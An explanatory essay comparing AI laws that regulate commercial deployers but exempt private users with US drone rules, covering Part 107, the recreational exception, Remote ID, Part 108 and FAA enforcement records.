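# Regulating commercial AI deployers while exempting private use: what drone rules show

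## What does it mean to regulate commercial AI use and exempt private use?

Several governments regulate artificial intelligence (AI) by placing duties on the organisations that build it or use it in their work. People who use AI for their own purposes usually fall outside these rules. The European Union's AI Act places duties on "deployers", the parties that use an AI system, but its definition of the term excludes personal, non-professional use. Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers automated decisions about jobs, homes, loans, insurance, health care and similar matters, and its duties on users apply to people and companies doing business in the state. Japan's *AI Guidelines for Business* (2026) are non-binding and are not intended for "non-business users".

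Exempting private use may leave the larger risk unregulated, because an individual can now download a capable AI model, alter it and run it on a home computer, where no company sees what it does. Drones offer a rough precedent. US aviation law treats drone flights for work and for fun differently, and there are records of penalties and incidents under those rules to examine.

### The parties

A developer trains an AI model or puts it on the market. EU law calls the developer a "provider", but the Japanese guidelines use "AI provider" for a business that builds AI into a product or service for others. A commercial deployer is a business or other organisation that uses an AI system in its work, such as a bank that uses one to score loan applications. A private user is an individual who uses AI for personal, non-professional purposes.

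The same person can be both a private and a professional user in one day. A teacher who plans a family holiday with a chatbot is a private user. If she marks essays with it that evening, her use is professional, even though she is using the same account and laptop. *Responsible AI in Business* (2026), a guide to the EU rules for companies, warns that even voluntary work for an association can take a person out of the exemption.

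The fourth party, a person who modifies a model that someone else trained and publishes the result for free, is harder to place. According to the European Commission's *Article 3*, an official online copy of the AI Act's definitions, a provider can be a natural person and can supply the model "for payment or free of charge", so giving a model away does not by itself exempt anyone. But the same article ties supply on the market to "a commercial activity", which makes it arguable whether a hobbyist is covered. Colorado's law draws the line differently. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains that a person who deliberately and materially changes what a system is for can count as its developer, but that the law exempts developers who do not actually know that others are using their product in decisions the law covers.

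### Three situations under one name

"Private use" covers at least three situations, and they differ in who can see the activity and who can stop it.

In the most common kind of private use, a person uses a hosted model, meaning one that runs on the computers of its developer or another service. *From asking to doing* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company's chatbot, ChatGPT, has more than one billion users. The United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, a summary of research by Harvard, Duke and OpenAI, reports that over 70% of messages were unrelated to work by mid-2025, up from 53% a year earlier. At 2.5 billion messages a day, that is at least 1.75 billion non-work messages. Anthropic (2026) classified 42% of conversations on its chatbot site, Claude.ai, as personal in February 2026, up from 35% the previous November.

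Even when these users are exempt, the company that provides the model can monitor their requests, refuse them and close accounts. It can also estimate what the use is for, though the type of account is a poor guide. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers only accounts that individuals generally manage, but still contains enough work messages for OpenAI's economists to analyse them separately.

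The second situation is a person running an open-weight model at home. The developer of such a model has released its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so anyone can download, run and alter it. No company handles the requests after the download, so nobody can count them or sort them into work and leisure. The best available substitute is a count of downloads. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, analysed 2.2 billion downloads up to August 2025 from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. They caution that downloads are at best a proxy for real use. The mean size of the models downloaded in 2025 was about 20 billion parameters, but the median was only 406 million, which is small enough for an ordinary laptop. A minority of people with powerful machines pulled the mean up. If dangerous uses need large models, the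 people who matter for this question are far fewer than the people who download models.

The third situation is sharing a model or tool without charge. "Private" may be the wrong word for this, because even a person with no business and no income from the work can reach thousands of strangers with one upload, and each of them can run it out of sight. Such sharing is also common. Longpre and colleagues found that models from users with no affiliation rose from 17% of downloads before 2022 to 39% in 2025, while the share from companies fell from about 70% to 37%. They also describe a new layer of intermediaries who repackage large developers' models. Some fine-tune a model (train it further on new examples), and others quantize it (store its parameters less precisely, so that it fits on a smaller machine). Three such groups accounted for over 22% of downloads in the most recent year of the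 data.

*Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) searched the description pages of models, datasets and demonstration apps across the whole of Hugging Face for references to the AI Act. By September 2026, the site held over three million public model repositories. Of more than 4.2 million pages, 1,394 mentioned the Act, or about one in 3,000. Most of those mentions were a sentence or a paragraph about who is responsible, with little on how anyone had complied, and some owners passed the responsibility to whoever uses the model next. One owner claimed that the rules for general-purpose models did not apply because training the model had used too little computing power, but the Act's definition contains no such threshold.

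A publisher whose web page does not mention compliance has not necessarily broken the law. As Mojica-Hanke and colleagues allow, many publishers may have few legal duties or may address them elsewhere. But if a publisher leaves compliance to its users, and those users are private individuals without duties, then in practice nobody takes responsibility for it. Looking at the legal status of only the publisher or only the users would not reveal this gap.

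### Why lawmakers exempt private use

The usual reasons for exempting private use are that it is small in scale, that the home is private, that people should be free to write and draw what they like, and that enforcement would cost too much. The closest legal precedent is the "household exemption" in EU data protection law, which frees individuals from that law's duties when they handle other people's data for purely personal ends. *Home is where the heart is* (van de Sloot, 2023) traces the exemption to around 1990, when ordinary citizens were acquiring personal computers. The European Commission thought private files were unlikely to cause harm, and it regarded household activity as part of private life. Van Alsenoy (2016) called some of the law's duties "excessively burdensome" for individuals, and van de Sloot notes that data protection authorities already lack staff. He adds that if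 they did monitor people at home in detail, this might do more harm than the problem it was meant to solve.

Van de Sloot also thinks the original reasons for the household exemption have weakened. Lawmakers in the 1990s had address books and diaries in mind, but people now hold far more sensitive data and have far more powerful tools. His example is a man who uses private photographs of his former girlfriend to make a deepfake sex video on his own computer and tells their friends about it. The exemption covers making and keeping the video. The law applies once he spreads it, but by then the damage may be irreparable. As a counterargument, van de Sloot compares the video to an explicit drawing that never leaves the house, which few people would want the state to police.

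The reasons for exempting private use apply more strongly to some activities than to others. Privacy strongly supports exempting what a person does alone at a keyboard, but only weakly supports exempting what they upload for anyone to download. The argument that private use is small in scale also fails for a popular upload. The cost of enforcement depends on how many people a regulator would have to watch, and there are far fewer companies serving chatbots, or publishers of the most popular modified models, than the billion people who use chatbots.

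### What "larger risk" can mean

People who disagree about whether private or commercial AI use is riskier are often measuring different things. One may mean the total harm that each group causes, another the harm per use, and a third the worst single event that could happen. The AI Act's definition of risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. To compare two groups of different sizes, a third factor is necessary:

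expected harm = number of uses × probability of harm per use × severity of the harm

The following numbers are invented to show how the formula behaves. To keep the arithmetic simple, each firm or person counts as one use per year.

| | Commercial deployers | Private users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number | 10,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Chance that each causes a harm in a year | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
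| Expected harms in a year | 100 | 100 |

Each group causes 100 harms, so the group whose harms are more severe does more damage. If the average harm from a firm costs the victim $50,000 and the average harm from a private user costs $5,000, commercial use does $5 million in damage and private use does $500,000. If the two costs were reversed, private use would do ten times as much damage as commercial use.

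In the middle row, each firm is a thousand times as likely to cause harm as each private user. A regulator would on average have to inspect 100 firms to reach one that causes harm during the year, but 100,000 homes to reach one such private user. So a government could reasonably regulate only the firms even if it believed the two totals were equal.

But that comparison depends on the unit being counted. Suppose each firm uses its system to make 1,000 decisions a year about job applicants. Together the firms make ten million decisions, and the chance of harm per decision is 1 in 100,000, the same as for a private user in the table. (Private users would also look safer if each of their requests were counted.) Exposure is the amount of activity against which incidents are counted, and a claim that one group is "safer" means little until its exposure is known. As the download figures suggest,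 nobody knows the exposure well for models that run at home.

A record of past incidents can miss the risk of a rare disaster. Suppose, as one more invented assumption, that each year one private user in a billion causes a disaster as bad as 100,000 ordinary harms. With ten million users, the chance of a disaster in any year is about 1 in 100, so a regulator could watch for decades and see none. Yet the disaster adds 0.01 × 100,000 = 1,000 to the yearly expected harm, ten times what the ordinary incidents contribute. A clean record is therefore poor evidence about rare, very large harms, even though it is good evidence about common ones. Much of the worry about open-weight models concerns these rare harms, whose probability is disputed and hard to settle from past incidents.

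It also matters who suffers the harm. A person who follows bad medical advice from a chatbot may hurt only himself, and many legal systems give adults wide freedom to take such risks. But the woman in van de Sloot's deepfake example took no risk. The European Commission's *Recital 13*, an explanatory passage of the AI Act, acknowledges that an AI system can affect people other than the deployer. This is just as true when the user is a private individual. The formula adds up harms to both users and bystanders, but the case for regulating private use rests mostly on harm to bystanders.

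### Why compare AI with drones?

Small drones, those under 55 pounds, are cheap and widely owned, and the same drone can be used to film a wedding for a fee or flown for fun. US law regulates these uses differently based on their purpose. This makes drones a closer match for AI than medicines or passenger aircraft, where private individuals rarely operate the dangerous technology on their own. Bystanders also bear much of the risk from both drones and AI.

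American drone rules apply to hobbyists as well as businesses. According to *Recreational Flyers & Community-Based Organizations*, from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), small drones fall by default under a set of rules known as Part 107, which covers commercial flights and most others. Flying purely for fun falls under a "limited statutory exception", whose conditions include a free safety test and limits on where and how high to fly. A hobbyist who breaks these conditions may face enforcement action.

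Payment does not decide which rules apply to a drone flight. In the FAA's examples, a person who photographs a high school football game for the school's website needs to follow Part 107, and a volunteer who surveys a coastline for a charity may need to as well. The FAA advises, "When in doubt, assume Part 107."

The AI Act treats private users differently from the drone rules. A person whose use is personal and non-professional is not a deployer, and does not have to pass a test, register or meet any other conditions to stay outside that definition. The drone exception is conditional, so its record cannot show directly what happens when a government exempts private users outright.

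## How do US drone rules treat commercial and recreational flying?

Part 107 applies to small drones by default. The eCFR's *Part 107—Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2016), the government's online copy of the rules, lists only four exclusions. One is for aircraft that come under 49 U.S.C. 44809, the recreational exception, and the others are for air carriers and for operators flying under some other FAA approval. A farmer who checks his own fences with a drone fits none of them, so he comes under Part 107 just as a wedding photographer does.

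### How purpose decides which rules apply

The exception is for drones "flown strictly for recreational purposes". The FAA's examples of flights that fail this test include roof inspections and photographs that help to sell a property, as well as the school football pictures and the volunteer's coastline survey. In each case somebody wants the result of the flight, not only the flying. The FAA does not specify whose roof, so a homeowner who checks her own gutters would be wise to treat that flight as Part 107 too.

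The test applies to each flight, not to the person or the drone. If someone flies for fun in the morning and films a house for an estate agent in the afternoon, different rules govern the two flights. Registration is less flexible. According to the FAA's *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS)*, part of a manual for pilots, an owner must register either under Part 107 or as a recreational flyer, and cannot transfer a registration from one to the other.

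According to the same manual, Part 107 flights can also be recreational. A hobbyist with the right certificate may therefore fly under the stricter Part 107 rules, but a business can never use the lighter recreational ones. This explains the FAA's advice to assume Part 107 when in doubt. A certificated pilot who follows all the Part 107 rules on a pleasure flight has broken no rules, while someone who treats a work flight as recreation has probably flown without the required certificate. For someone without a certificate, following the advice means not flying until it is clear which rules apply.

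Congress has also defined "recreational" broadly. Under a note in the U.S. Code's *Exception for limited recreational operations of unmanned aircraft*, flights by schools and universities for education or research count as recreational, even when the federal government sponsors the research. A university team on a government grant can thus use the exception, while an unpaid volunteer who photographs a beach for a charity may not be able to. This distinction does not follow risk, since the volunteer may well be flying a safer drone in an emptier place.

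Part 107 covers routine work with a small drone that the pilot can see. The FAA puts some other work flights under Part 91, the general operating rules for aircraft, usually with waivers. These include parcel delivery beyond the pilot's sight, crop spraying, police monitoring of events and support for wildfire crews.

### The eight conditions for hobby flying

Section 44809 lets a person fly a small drone without an FAA certificate or other operating authority if the flight meets all of these conditions:

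1. The flight is strictly recreational.
2. The flyer follows the safety guidelines of a community-based organisation, developed in coordination with the FAA.
3. The flyer keeps the drone in sight, or an observer does so while standing next to the flyer and in direct communication.
4. The drone gives way to crewed aircraft and does not interfere with them.
5. In controlled airspace, which is mostly found around airports, the flyer has FAA authorisation before take-off.
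6. In uncontrolled airspace, the drone stays within 400 feet of the ground, unless the FAA has set another ceiling, and obeys any flight restrictions.
7. The flyer has passed a test of aeronautical knowledge and safety, and can show proof.
8. The owner has registered and marked the drone as the law requires, and can show proof.

Whether or not a flight meets these conditions, the FAA can take action against anyone who endangers the airspace.

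The second condition gives private associations a role in federal regulation. To qualify, an association must be an FAA-recognised, non-profit membership body that aims to further model aviation and supports local clubs and flying sites. Its guidelines must cover the assembly and operation of model aircraft and the safety of people and property on the ground. Flyers must follow the guidelines but don't have to join an association, though the FAA encourages it. This lets people who know the hobby decide much of the detail. It also relies on flyers knowing that the associations exist, and someone who buys a drone and flies it the same day may be outside the exception without realising it.

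A recreational flyer who misses one condition loses the whole exception. Suppose a woman registers her drone, keeps it low and close, and stays far from any airport, but never takes the free safety test. Her flight does not meet the seventh condition, so she must follow Part 107, the general drone rules, which require a remote pilot certificate. She has no certificate, so she is violating Part 107 even if she flies carefully.

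Recreational flyers take an online test called TRUST, which has no minimum age and is run by volunteer organisations vetted by the FAA. An applicant for a Part 107 certificate, by contrast, must be at least 16, read, speak, write and understand English, and pass an examination on thirteen subjects, including weather, airspace, loading, radio procedure and emergencies. Anyone who fails must wait 14 days to retake it, and pilots must refresh their knowledge every 24 months. People who already hold a licence to fly crewed aircraft can take a training course instead of the examination if their flight reviews are up to date.

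### The two sets of rules side by side

The table compares the main requirements. "None" in the right-hand column means that section 44809 contains no such rule, though the community guidelines may.

| | Part 107 | Recreational exception |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test or certificate | Remote pilot certificate, with renewed training or testing every 24 months | Free online safety test; no certificate |
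| Registration | Every drone of any weight, each with its own number | Drones over 0.55 pounds; one number for all of a flyer's drones |
| Remote ID | Every drone, except at exempt sites | Every drone that the owner has registered or must register, except at exempt sites |
| Altitude | 400 feet above the ground, or above a structure if within 400 feet of it | 400 feet above the ground in uncontrolled airspace; higher at fixed sites with authorisation |
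| Line of sight | Required, but the FAA can waive it | Required |
| Controlled airspace | Prior authorisation | Prior authorisation |
| Flights over people | Only over participants or people under cover, or with a drone in one of four safety categories | None |
| Waivers | Available for ten listed rules | None |
| Accident reports | Within 10 days, for serious injury, loss of consciousness or more than $500 of damage to other property | None |
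| Penalties | Fines, and suspension or revocation of the certificate | Fines; usually no certificate to lose |

Commercial and recreational flyers must both keep the drone in sight, give way to crewed aircraft, get permission near airports and, in most places, stay below 400 feet. Both must also register and identify all but the lightest drones. Most of these rules protect people in other aircraft. A collision with a helicopter is just as bad when the drone is flown for recreation, so it is hard to think of a reason to relax these rules for hobbyists.

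Part 107 adds a longer list of requirements. The pilot must inspect the drone before each flight, assess the weather and the people nearby, and have at least three miles of visibility. The drone may not exceed 100 miles per hour or carry hazardous material, and at night it needs a flashing light visible for three miles. One person may not fly two drones at once. The FAA can waive some of these limits for a pilot who describes the planned flight and shows it can be done safely. It cannot waive the ban on hazardous material, and it will not waive the line-of-sight rule for someone carrying other people's property for payment.

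The gap is widest for people on the ground. Part 107 generally forbids flying over anyone who is not taking part and has no shelter, unless the drone fits one of four categories:

- Category 1 drones weigh no more than 0.55 pounds and have no exposed rotating parts that would cut skin.
- Category 2 drones must not cause an injury as severe as one from a rigid object that transfers 11 foot-pounds of energy. That is about the energy of a two-pound weight dropped from five and a half feet.
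- Category 3 drones have a limit of 25 foot-pounds and may not fly over open-air crowds. They may fly over a closed site where everyone has had notice, or pass over other people without lingering.
- Category 4 drones have an airworthiness certificate, as an ordinary aircraft does.

For Categories 2 and 3, someone must show by test, analysis or inspection that the drone meets the limit, file a declaration with the FAA, label the drone and report any safety defects found later. In practice, manufacturers do much of this work, so some of the protection is in place before a pilot takes off.

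Section 44809, the recreational exception, has no equivalent rule to protect people below. A hobbyist's duties towards them come from the community guidelines and the general power to punish dangerous flying. This is the hardest part of the exception to justify by risk alone, because a falling drone does the same damage whoever owns it. A defender could reply that hobbyists tend to fly over fields and back gardens, but the exception does not require them to.

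Accident reporting rules also differ, which affects any comparison of the two groups' safety. A Part 107 pilot whose drone breaks a $600 window must report it to the FAA. A hobbyist who does the same has no such duty under section 44809, so his accident may never enter an official record.

For the lightest drones, registration and Remote ID requirements can depend on the purpose of the flight. A hobbyist with a half-pound drone does not have to register it or equip it with Remote ID. If she uses the same drone to photograph a flat for a letting agent, she must do both. These requirements let the authorities identify the drone, even though it is no more dangerous when used commercially.

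Part 107, often called the commercial rule, places most of its duties on an individual. It makes the "remote pilot in command" directly responsible for the flight and the final authority over it. An estate agency that sends an employee to film a house needs a certificated pilot and a registered drone, but no company licence. AI laws that regulate commercial deployers mostly place duties on the organisation instead, and do not require the employee using the system to hold a licence.

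According to an April 2025 version of the FAA's manual, failing to register a drone can bring a civil penalty of up to $27,500, as well as criminal penalties. Hobbyists can face these penalties too.

### Remote ID and the sites exempt from it

Remote ID works somewhat like a number plate that a drone transmits by radio. The FAA's *Remote Identification of Drones* describes a signal, sent for example by Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, that people nearby can receive. According to the FAA's *Remote Identification for Drone Pilots*, a drone with built-in Remote ID equipment broadcasts its identity, location, altitude and velocity from take-off to shutdown. It also broadcasts the location of the control station, where the pilot is likely to be. The owner has to list the equipment's serial number when registering, so the FAA can match a signal to a name in its records.

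An owner can fit an older or home-built drone with a separate broadcast module. The module transmits the take-off point instead of the control station's position, so it is less reliable for locating a pilot who has moved since take-off. Perhaps for that reason, a person using a module must be able to see the drone throughout the flight and cannot rely on an observer instead.

The Remote ID duty has applied since 16 September 2023. Under the eCFR's *Subpart B—Operating Requirement*, it binds anyone who operates a drone that is registered or required to be, whatever the purpose of the flight. Nobody may disable the equipment, and if the broadcast stops in mid-flight, the pilot must land as soon as practicable. The FAA wants the signal so that it and the police can find the person controlling a drone that is flying dangerously or in a forbidden place. Before Remote ID, an officer who saw a drone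 over a stadium often had no way to tell who was flying it. The system still depends on compliance, because the FAA and police cannot use it to trace a drone that sends no signal.

The rules reserve places for hobbyists whose model aircraft have no Remote ID equipment. An FAA-recognised identification area, or FRIA, is a defined site where a drone without Remote ID may fly as long as both drone and pilot stay inside the boundary and the pilot can see the drone. Drones that have Remote ID must still broadcast there, according to the FAA.

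Only recognised community organisations and educational institutions can apply for one of these areas. According to the eCFR's *Subpart C—FAA-Recognized Identification Areas* (2021), the applicant must explain why the site is necessary, and the FAA may consider the safety of other aircraft and people on the ground, as well as the distance to other such sites. Approval lasts 48 months, but the FAA can end it sooner if the site may threaten safety or security, or if the applicant gave false information. A local club takes responsibility for its site, and its members can fly old models there without fitting each one with Remote ID equipment.

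Section 44809 separately provides for "fixed sites", where hobbyists can fly above 400 feet with authorisation. They can also fly models of 55 pounds or more there, under standards that a community organisation has written and the FAA has approved. A club field can be both a fixed site and an identification area, but it needs separate approval for each. In 2024 Congress told the FAA to prioritise requests for identification areas at fixed sites.

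### How hobby flying came under regulation

The conditions on hobby flying are fairly recent. In 1981 the FAA published voluntary safety advice for model aircraft. In 2007, as small drones became popular, the agency decided to treat commercial and recreational flying differently. Kavanaugh (2017), in *John Taylor v. Michael Huerta*, a federal appeals court judgment on drone registration, recounts that commercial operators then had to follow mandatory rules, including reporting what they were using the drone for, where and how often. The advice for hobbyists remained voluntary.

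Congress wrote that distinction into law in 2012. The FAA Modernization and Reform Act had the aim of opening American airspace to civil drones, and it ordered the FAA to produce a rule for small ones. The same Act protected the older hobby. Its section 336 barred the agency from making "any rule or regulation" about a model aircraft that met five conditions. As Garland (2018), in *John A. Taylor v. Federal Aviation Administration*, lists them, the aircraft had to:

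- fly strictly for hobby or recreation;
- follow community safety guidelines, within the programming of a nationwide organisation;
- weigh no more than 55 pounds;
- give way to crewed aircraft;
- fly within five miles of an airport only after the operator had notified the airport and its control tower.

The law also defined a model aircraft as one that its operator could see. The law required no test or registration and set no altitude limit, though the FAA could act against people who endangered the airspace.

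Drones kept selling, and safety incidents increased. In response, the FAA began requiring hobbyists to register in December 2015. They had to give their names and addresses, pay $5 and mark their aircraft with a number. Those who refused risked fines and up to three years in prison.

Part 107 followed in June 2016, prompted by the 2012 Act's separate instruction to make room for civil drones. Until then the FAA had approved commercial operators through individual exemptions, a practice that its *Drone Normalization* (2026) dates from 2014. Part 107 was a general rule that let businesses fly without individual exemptions. It exempted model aircraft that met the five conditions and applied to those that did not, so it was already the default, as it is today.

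John Taylor, a model aircraft hobbyist in the Washington area, challenged the registration rule in court. The FAA argued that an old statute already required all aircraft to be registered, and that it was merely starting to enforce that requirement for model aircraft. In May 2017 the court disagreed. Kavanaugh reasoned that the agency had imposed new fees, paperwork and penalties on people who previously had no such obligations, which section 336 prohibited. The FAA also argued that registration would improve safety. Kavanaugh accepted that it might, but held that a policy benefit could not override the text. He wrote that Congress could change the law, but took no position on whether it should.

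The court based its judgment on who had the power to regulate hobby drones. It did not find that they were safe or that registration was a bad idea. The law firm Katten said at the time that any further regulation of hobby drones would need authority from Congress, which was renewing the FAA's legislation that year.

Within months, in December 2017, Congress passed the annual defence act, which provided that the registration rules "shall be restored to effect", as quoted by Rupprecht Law, the firm of one of the lawyers involved in the challenge. The FAA could again register hobbyists, but Section 336 remained, so the agency still could not write new rules for those who met the five conditions.

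Taylor had meanwhile challenged the 2016 rule in a second case, which he lost in July 2018. Garland held that the rule did not regulate hobbyists who met the 2012 Act's conditions, apart from a ban on endangering others that the Act allowed, and that the FAA could regulate hobbyists who missed a condition. The decision confirmed the default, but it also showed that the agency could require little of hobbyists who met the conditions.

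On 5 October 2018 Congress repealed section 336 and enacted section 44809. The new section expressly permits the FAA to make general rules on registration, marking and remote identification, including for hobbyists. Section 336 had blocked these kinds of rule. Section 44809 doesn't state a motive, but the change suggests that Congress wanted hobbyists' drones to be identifiable, since a requirement to broadcast an identity is of limited use to the police if the largest group of amateurs is exempt.

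Section 336 of the 2012 law barred the FAA from making rules about model aircraft that met five conditions. Its 2018 replacement, Section 44809, instead lets people fly without a certificate if the flight meets eight conditions. The additions are a test, registration and an altitude limit, and the duty to notify a nearby airport became a duty to obtain authorisation. The 2012 law also referred to community guidelines from a nationwide organisation, which the 2018 law requires the organisation to develop in coordination with the FAA.

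The rules for commercial pilots loosened over the same period. The original Part 107 allowed flights only in daylight and twilight unless the operator had a waiver. Amendments in 2021 let pilots with up-to-date training and suitable lights fly at night without one, and created the four categories for flying over people. The rules for the two groups are therefore more alike than they were in 2016, and those for hobbyists have changed more.

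### Europe sorts flights by risk

The European Union chose not to depend on purpose. Its Regulation 2019/947, which has applied since the end of 2020, treats a hobbyist and a professional alike if they fly the same drone in the same way. It divides flights into three categories:

- The open category is for low-risk flights and needs no prior authorisation. The drone must weigh less than 25 kilograms, stay within 120 metres of the ground and normally remain in the pilot's sight.
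- The specific category is for flights that break one of those limits, such as a flight beyond the pilot's sight. The operator usually has to assess the risk and obtain an authorisation from the national aviation authority. For some standard types of flight, a declaration is enough.
- The certified category is for flights with risks closer to those of ordinary aviation, such as carrying passengers. It requires certification of the drone and the operator and, where appropriate, a licensed pilot.

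Within the open category, the rules depend mainly on the drone's weight and its distance from people. A drone under 250 grams may fly over bystanders, but not over crowds. A drone of up to four kilograms, if it carries the right class label, must normally stay 30 metres from uninvolved people, and its pilot must pass an extra examination. Heavier drones must stay 150 metres from residential, commercial, industrial and recreational areas. Operators must register if their drone weighs 250 grams or more. They must also register if a lighter drone has a camera or another sensor that can capture personal data, unless the drone is a toy. This last rule concerns privacy, which is not a factor in the American weight threshold.

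Under Europe's system, the volunteer on the coastline needs to know how heavy her drone is and who is underneath it, but her reasons for flying do not matter. An inspector can also check weight and distance more easily than motive. However, every casual flyer has to learn a more elaborate set of classes and distances. Europe still treats some hobbyists differently. National authorities can authorise model aircraft clubs to fly under their own established procedures, which gives organised groups with a safety record some flexibility.

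### Part 108 and the move from pilots to organisations

The United States is preparing its own rule change for flights beyond the pilot's line of sight, which large-scale drone delivery depends on. The FAA (2025) published a proposed rule, Part 108, on 7 August 2025. The proposal had drawn more than a million comments by January 2026, when the agency reopened the consultation. In *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations*, the FAA sought further views on right of way and on the devices aircraft use to broadcast their positions. According to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026), the final text has been under White House review since 10 July 2026, and the law requires the FAA to issue it by 7 December. It was still under review on 3 December.

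Part 107 requires a small drone to give way to every other aircraft. A disputed provision of the proposal would, as Ryan describes it, reverse this rule in some circumstances, so that a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position would have to yield to the drone. The reversal would not apply near airports at take-off and landing, in the busier classes of controlled airspace or over the most densely populated areas. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has separately found gaps in the FAA's planning for how crewed aircraft and drones will avoid each other.

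The proposal also shifts responsibility from the individual pilot to the operator. Part 107 relies on a certificated person who watches one drone, which makes little sense when software flies a fleet beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS). The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* sets out two levels of approval for operators. Smaller, lower-risk operations would need a permit, while those with larger fleets or heavier, faster drones would need an operating certificate, which would also require a formal safety management system and a training programme.

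Under the FAA's proposed Part 108 rule, a certificated operator would have to appoint an operations supervisor, responsible for overall safety and security, and flight coordinators to oversee flights and intervene if necessary. Neither would need a pilot's certificate. *FAA's Proposed Part 108 Rule*, an article on pilot training in the drone trade publication Autonomy Global, describes this as a radical shift away from "individual pilot licensing". Both could still face government security checks, including fingerprinting and a criminal records search.

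Operators would also have to record each flight's purpose, path and staff, and protect their networks against attack. They would have to report malfunctions that led to flights into unauthorised areas, security breaches and damage above $500, as well as each drone's total flight hours. Part 107 does not require operators to report flight hours, and nobody can calculate accidents per hour flown without them.

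The FAA's proposed Part 108 would cover some recreational flying, though accounts differ. DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025), a law firm's summary, states that Part 108 does not cover recreational flights, but the FAA's fact sheet lists recreational operations among those that could receive a permit. The firm most likely means ordinary hobby flights within sight, which would stay under section 44809, while a hobbyist who wanted to fly further could apply for a permit. Autonomy Global's *White Paper Part 108 NPRM* (2025) supports this reading. It cites a provision that would have recreational operators give the FAA a physical address, while other operators must maintain a principal base of operations in the United States.

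## How have the drone rules been enforced, and against whom?

Between October 2015 and October 2018, FAA inspectors recorded about 5,500 occurrences involving small drones, and the agency imposed 51 fines, according to an audit the Government Accountability Office (GAO) completed in October 2019. Some occurrences were only general inquiries, which explains part of the gap. Inspectors also often could not find out who was flying, and when they could, FAA policy was to try education first.

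### From a report to a penalty

A case begins when an inspector at one of the FAA's 78 district offices learns of a possible violation. The tip may come from the police, a member of the public or an air traffic controller relaying what a pilot saw. The inspector then has to identify the operator, and the investigation stops if that isn't possible. Otherwise, the inspector has to notify the operator and establish what happened and why.

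GAO interviewed inspectors at 11 district offices, and those at seven considered police reports the most useful source. One office explained that these reports typically identify the operator. Sightings from the air were much less helpful. One office received them daily from air traffic controllers but did not try to open investigations, because the reports generally contained no leads to the operator. Radar does not usually detect small drones, which can take off from almost anywhere, and investigators often have no aircraft to examine.

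Even with a drone's registration number, FAA inspectors in 2019 could not search the register of small drones for the owner's name themselves. They had to ask one of about 15 special agents, who were also the contacts for roughly 20,000 police agencies. At nine of the 11 police agencies GAO interviewed, officers did not always know how to respond to a drone incident or what to tell the FAA.

Businesses are easier to find than hobbyists because they have to make their names known to get customers, and their competitors have a reason to report them. Inspectors at one office had received complaints from registered drone operators about unregistered rivals doing commercial work, such as property photography, and could open investigations on that basis. A hobbyist who flies alone has no competitors and may leave no trace unless he posts a video. Inspectors at two offices said that YouTube and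 Facebook videos can provide evidence once somebody has alerted them to a violation.

If the evidence shows a violation, the inspector chooses among three kinds of response:

- A compliance action corrects or educates the operator, for example through counselling or extra training.
- An administrative action is a formal warning notice or letter of correction.
- A legal enforcement action is a fine, which the FAA calls a civil penalty, or the suspension or revocation of a certificate.

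*An Analysis of Federal Aviation Administration Enforcement Actions Against sUAS Operators* (Simoneau, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) describes the legal enforcement process. The FAA's lawyers send the operator a notice with the facts, the rules broken and the proposed penalty. The operator has 15 days to respond and can ask for an informal conference, where the two sides often settle. If they do not, the FAA issues an order that the operator can appeal.

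### How the cases ended

GAO's figures for the three years to October 2018 show how few cases got that far.

| Outcome | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Occurrences recorded, including general inquiries | about 5,500 |
| Compliance actions | about 470 |
| Administrative actions | 44 |
| Fines | 51 |
| Certificate suspensions or revocations | 3 |

About one occurrence in ten led to some action, and one in a hundred led to a fine or the loss of a certificate. The fines ranged from $250 to $55,000. Most cases ended before reaching an enforcement investigation. Inspectors opened 158 such investigations in this period, and 98 of them (62%) ended in an administrative or legal action.

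The district offices differed widely in how many compliance actions they took. Over three years, 47 of the 78 offices took five or fewer each, while one took 59, more than double the number at any other. Its managers had made drones a priority several years earlier and had built contacts with the local police. The number of actions in an area therefore depends partly on how hard the local office looks for violations, and is a poor guide to how many people there break the rules.

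The FAA defended its preference for education with a study of its own files. Officials read a few hundred cases in which inspectors had identified the operator, and found that most operators had broken the rules unknowingly. This finding reasonably supports teaching beginners. However, the sample left out operators whom inspectors had failed to identify, and people who know their flight is illegal have more reason to avoid being found.

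### Hobbyists or professionals?

None of these totals shows how many of the operators were flying for fun. GAO's earlier report, *Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2018), lists 420 compliance actions, 49 administrative actions and 49 legal enforcement actions between June 2007 and May 2018, and notes that the FAA's data did not distinguish recreational from commercial users. The official totals therefore cannot show whether the FAA pursued one group harder than the other.

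Simoneau and colleagues analysed 62 cases from 2012 to 2020, using 505 pages of FAA documents obtained through a freedom of information request. They left out three cases against organisations, so their results describe how the FAA treats individuals, some of whom were flying for work. Fifty-five of the cases involved only a fine, five only a certificate, and one both. The FAA withdrew the remaining case without a penalty.

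The 62 cases contained 384 alleged violations, about six per case. Of the 317 that came under Part 107, the most common were:

- handling the controls without the necessary qualifications (36);
- careless or reckless flying (35);
- acting as the responsible pilot without a remote pilot certificate (33);
- flying an unregistered drone (27);
- failing to make the required checks before the flight (24).

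Flying over people and flying in controlled airspace without permission each accounted for only 15 charges under the main rule. A missing certificate is easier to prove than a dangerous flight because the FAA can check its own records. That may help explain why paperwork charges are so common, although Simoneau and colleagues see the pattern as a sign that the agency is worried about unqualified pilots.

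A charge under Part 107 does not show that a flight was commercial, because a hobbyist who fails to meet one condition of the recreational exception also falls under Part 107.

Some evidence suggests that hobbyists comply less than commercial pilots. In a survey by Huang and colleagues (2021), summarised by Simoneau and colleagues, 85% of commercial pilots said they followed the registration rule, compared with 53% of recreational pilots. For the altitude limit, the figures were 93% and 77%. People may be reluctant to admit breaking the law, so the true rates could be lower in both groups.

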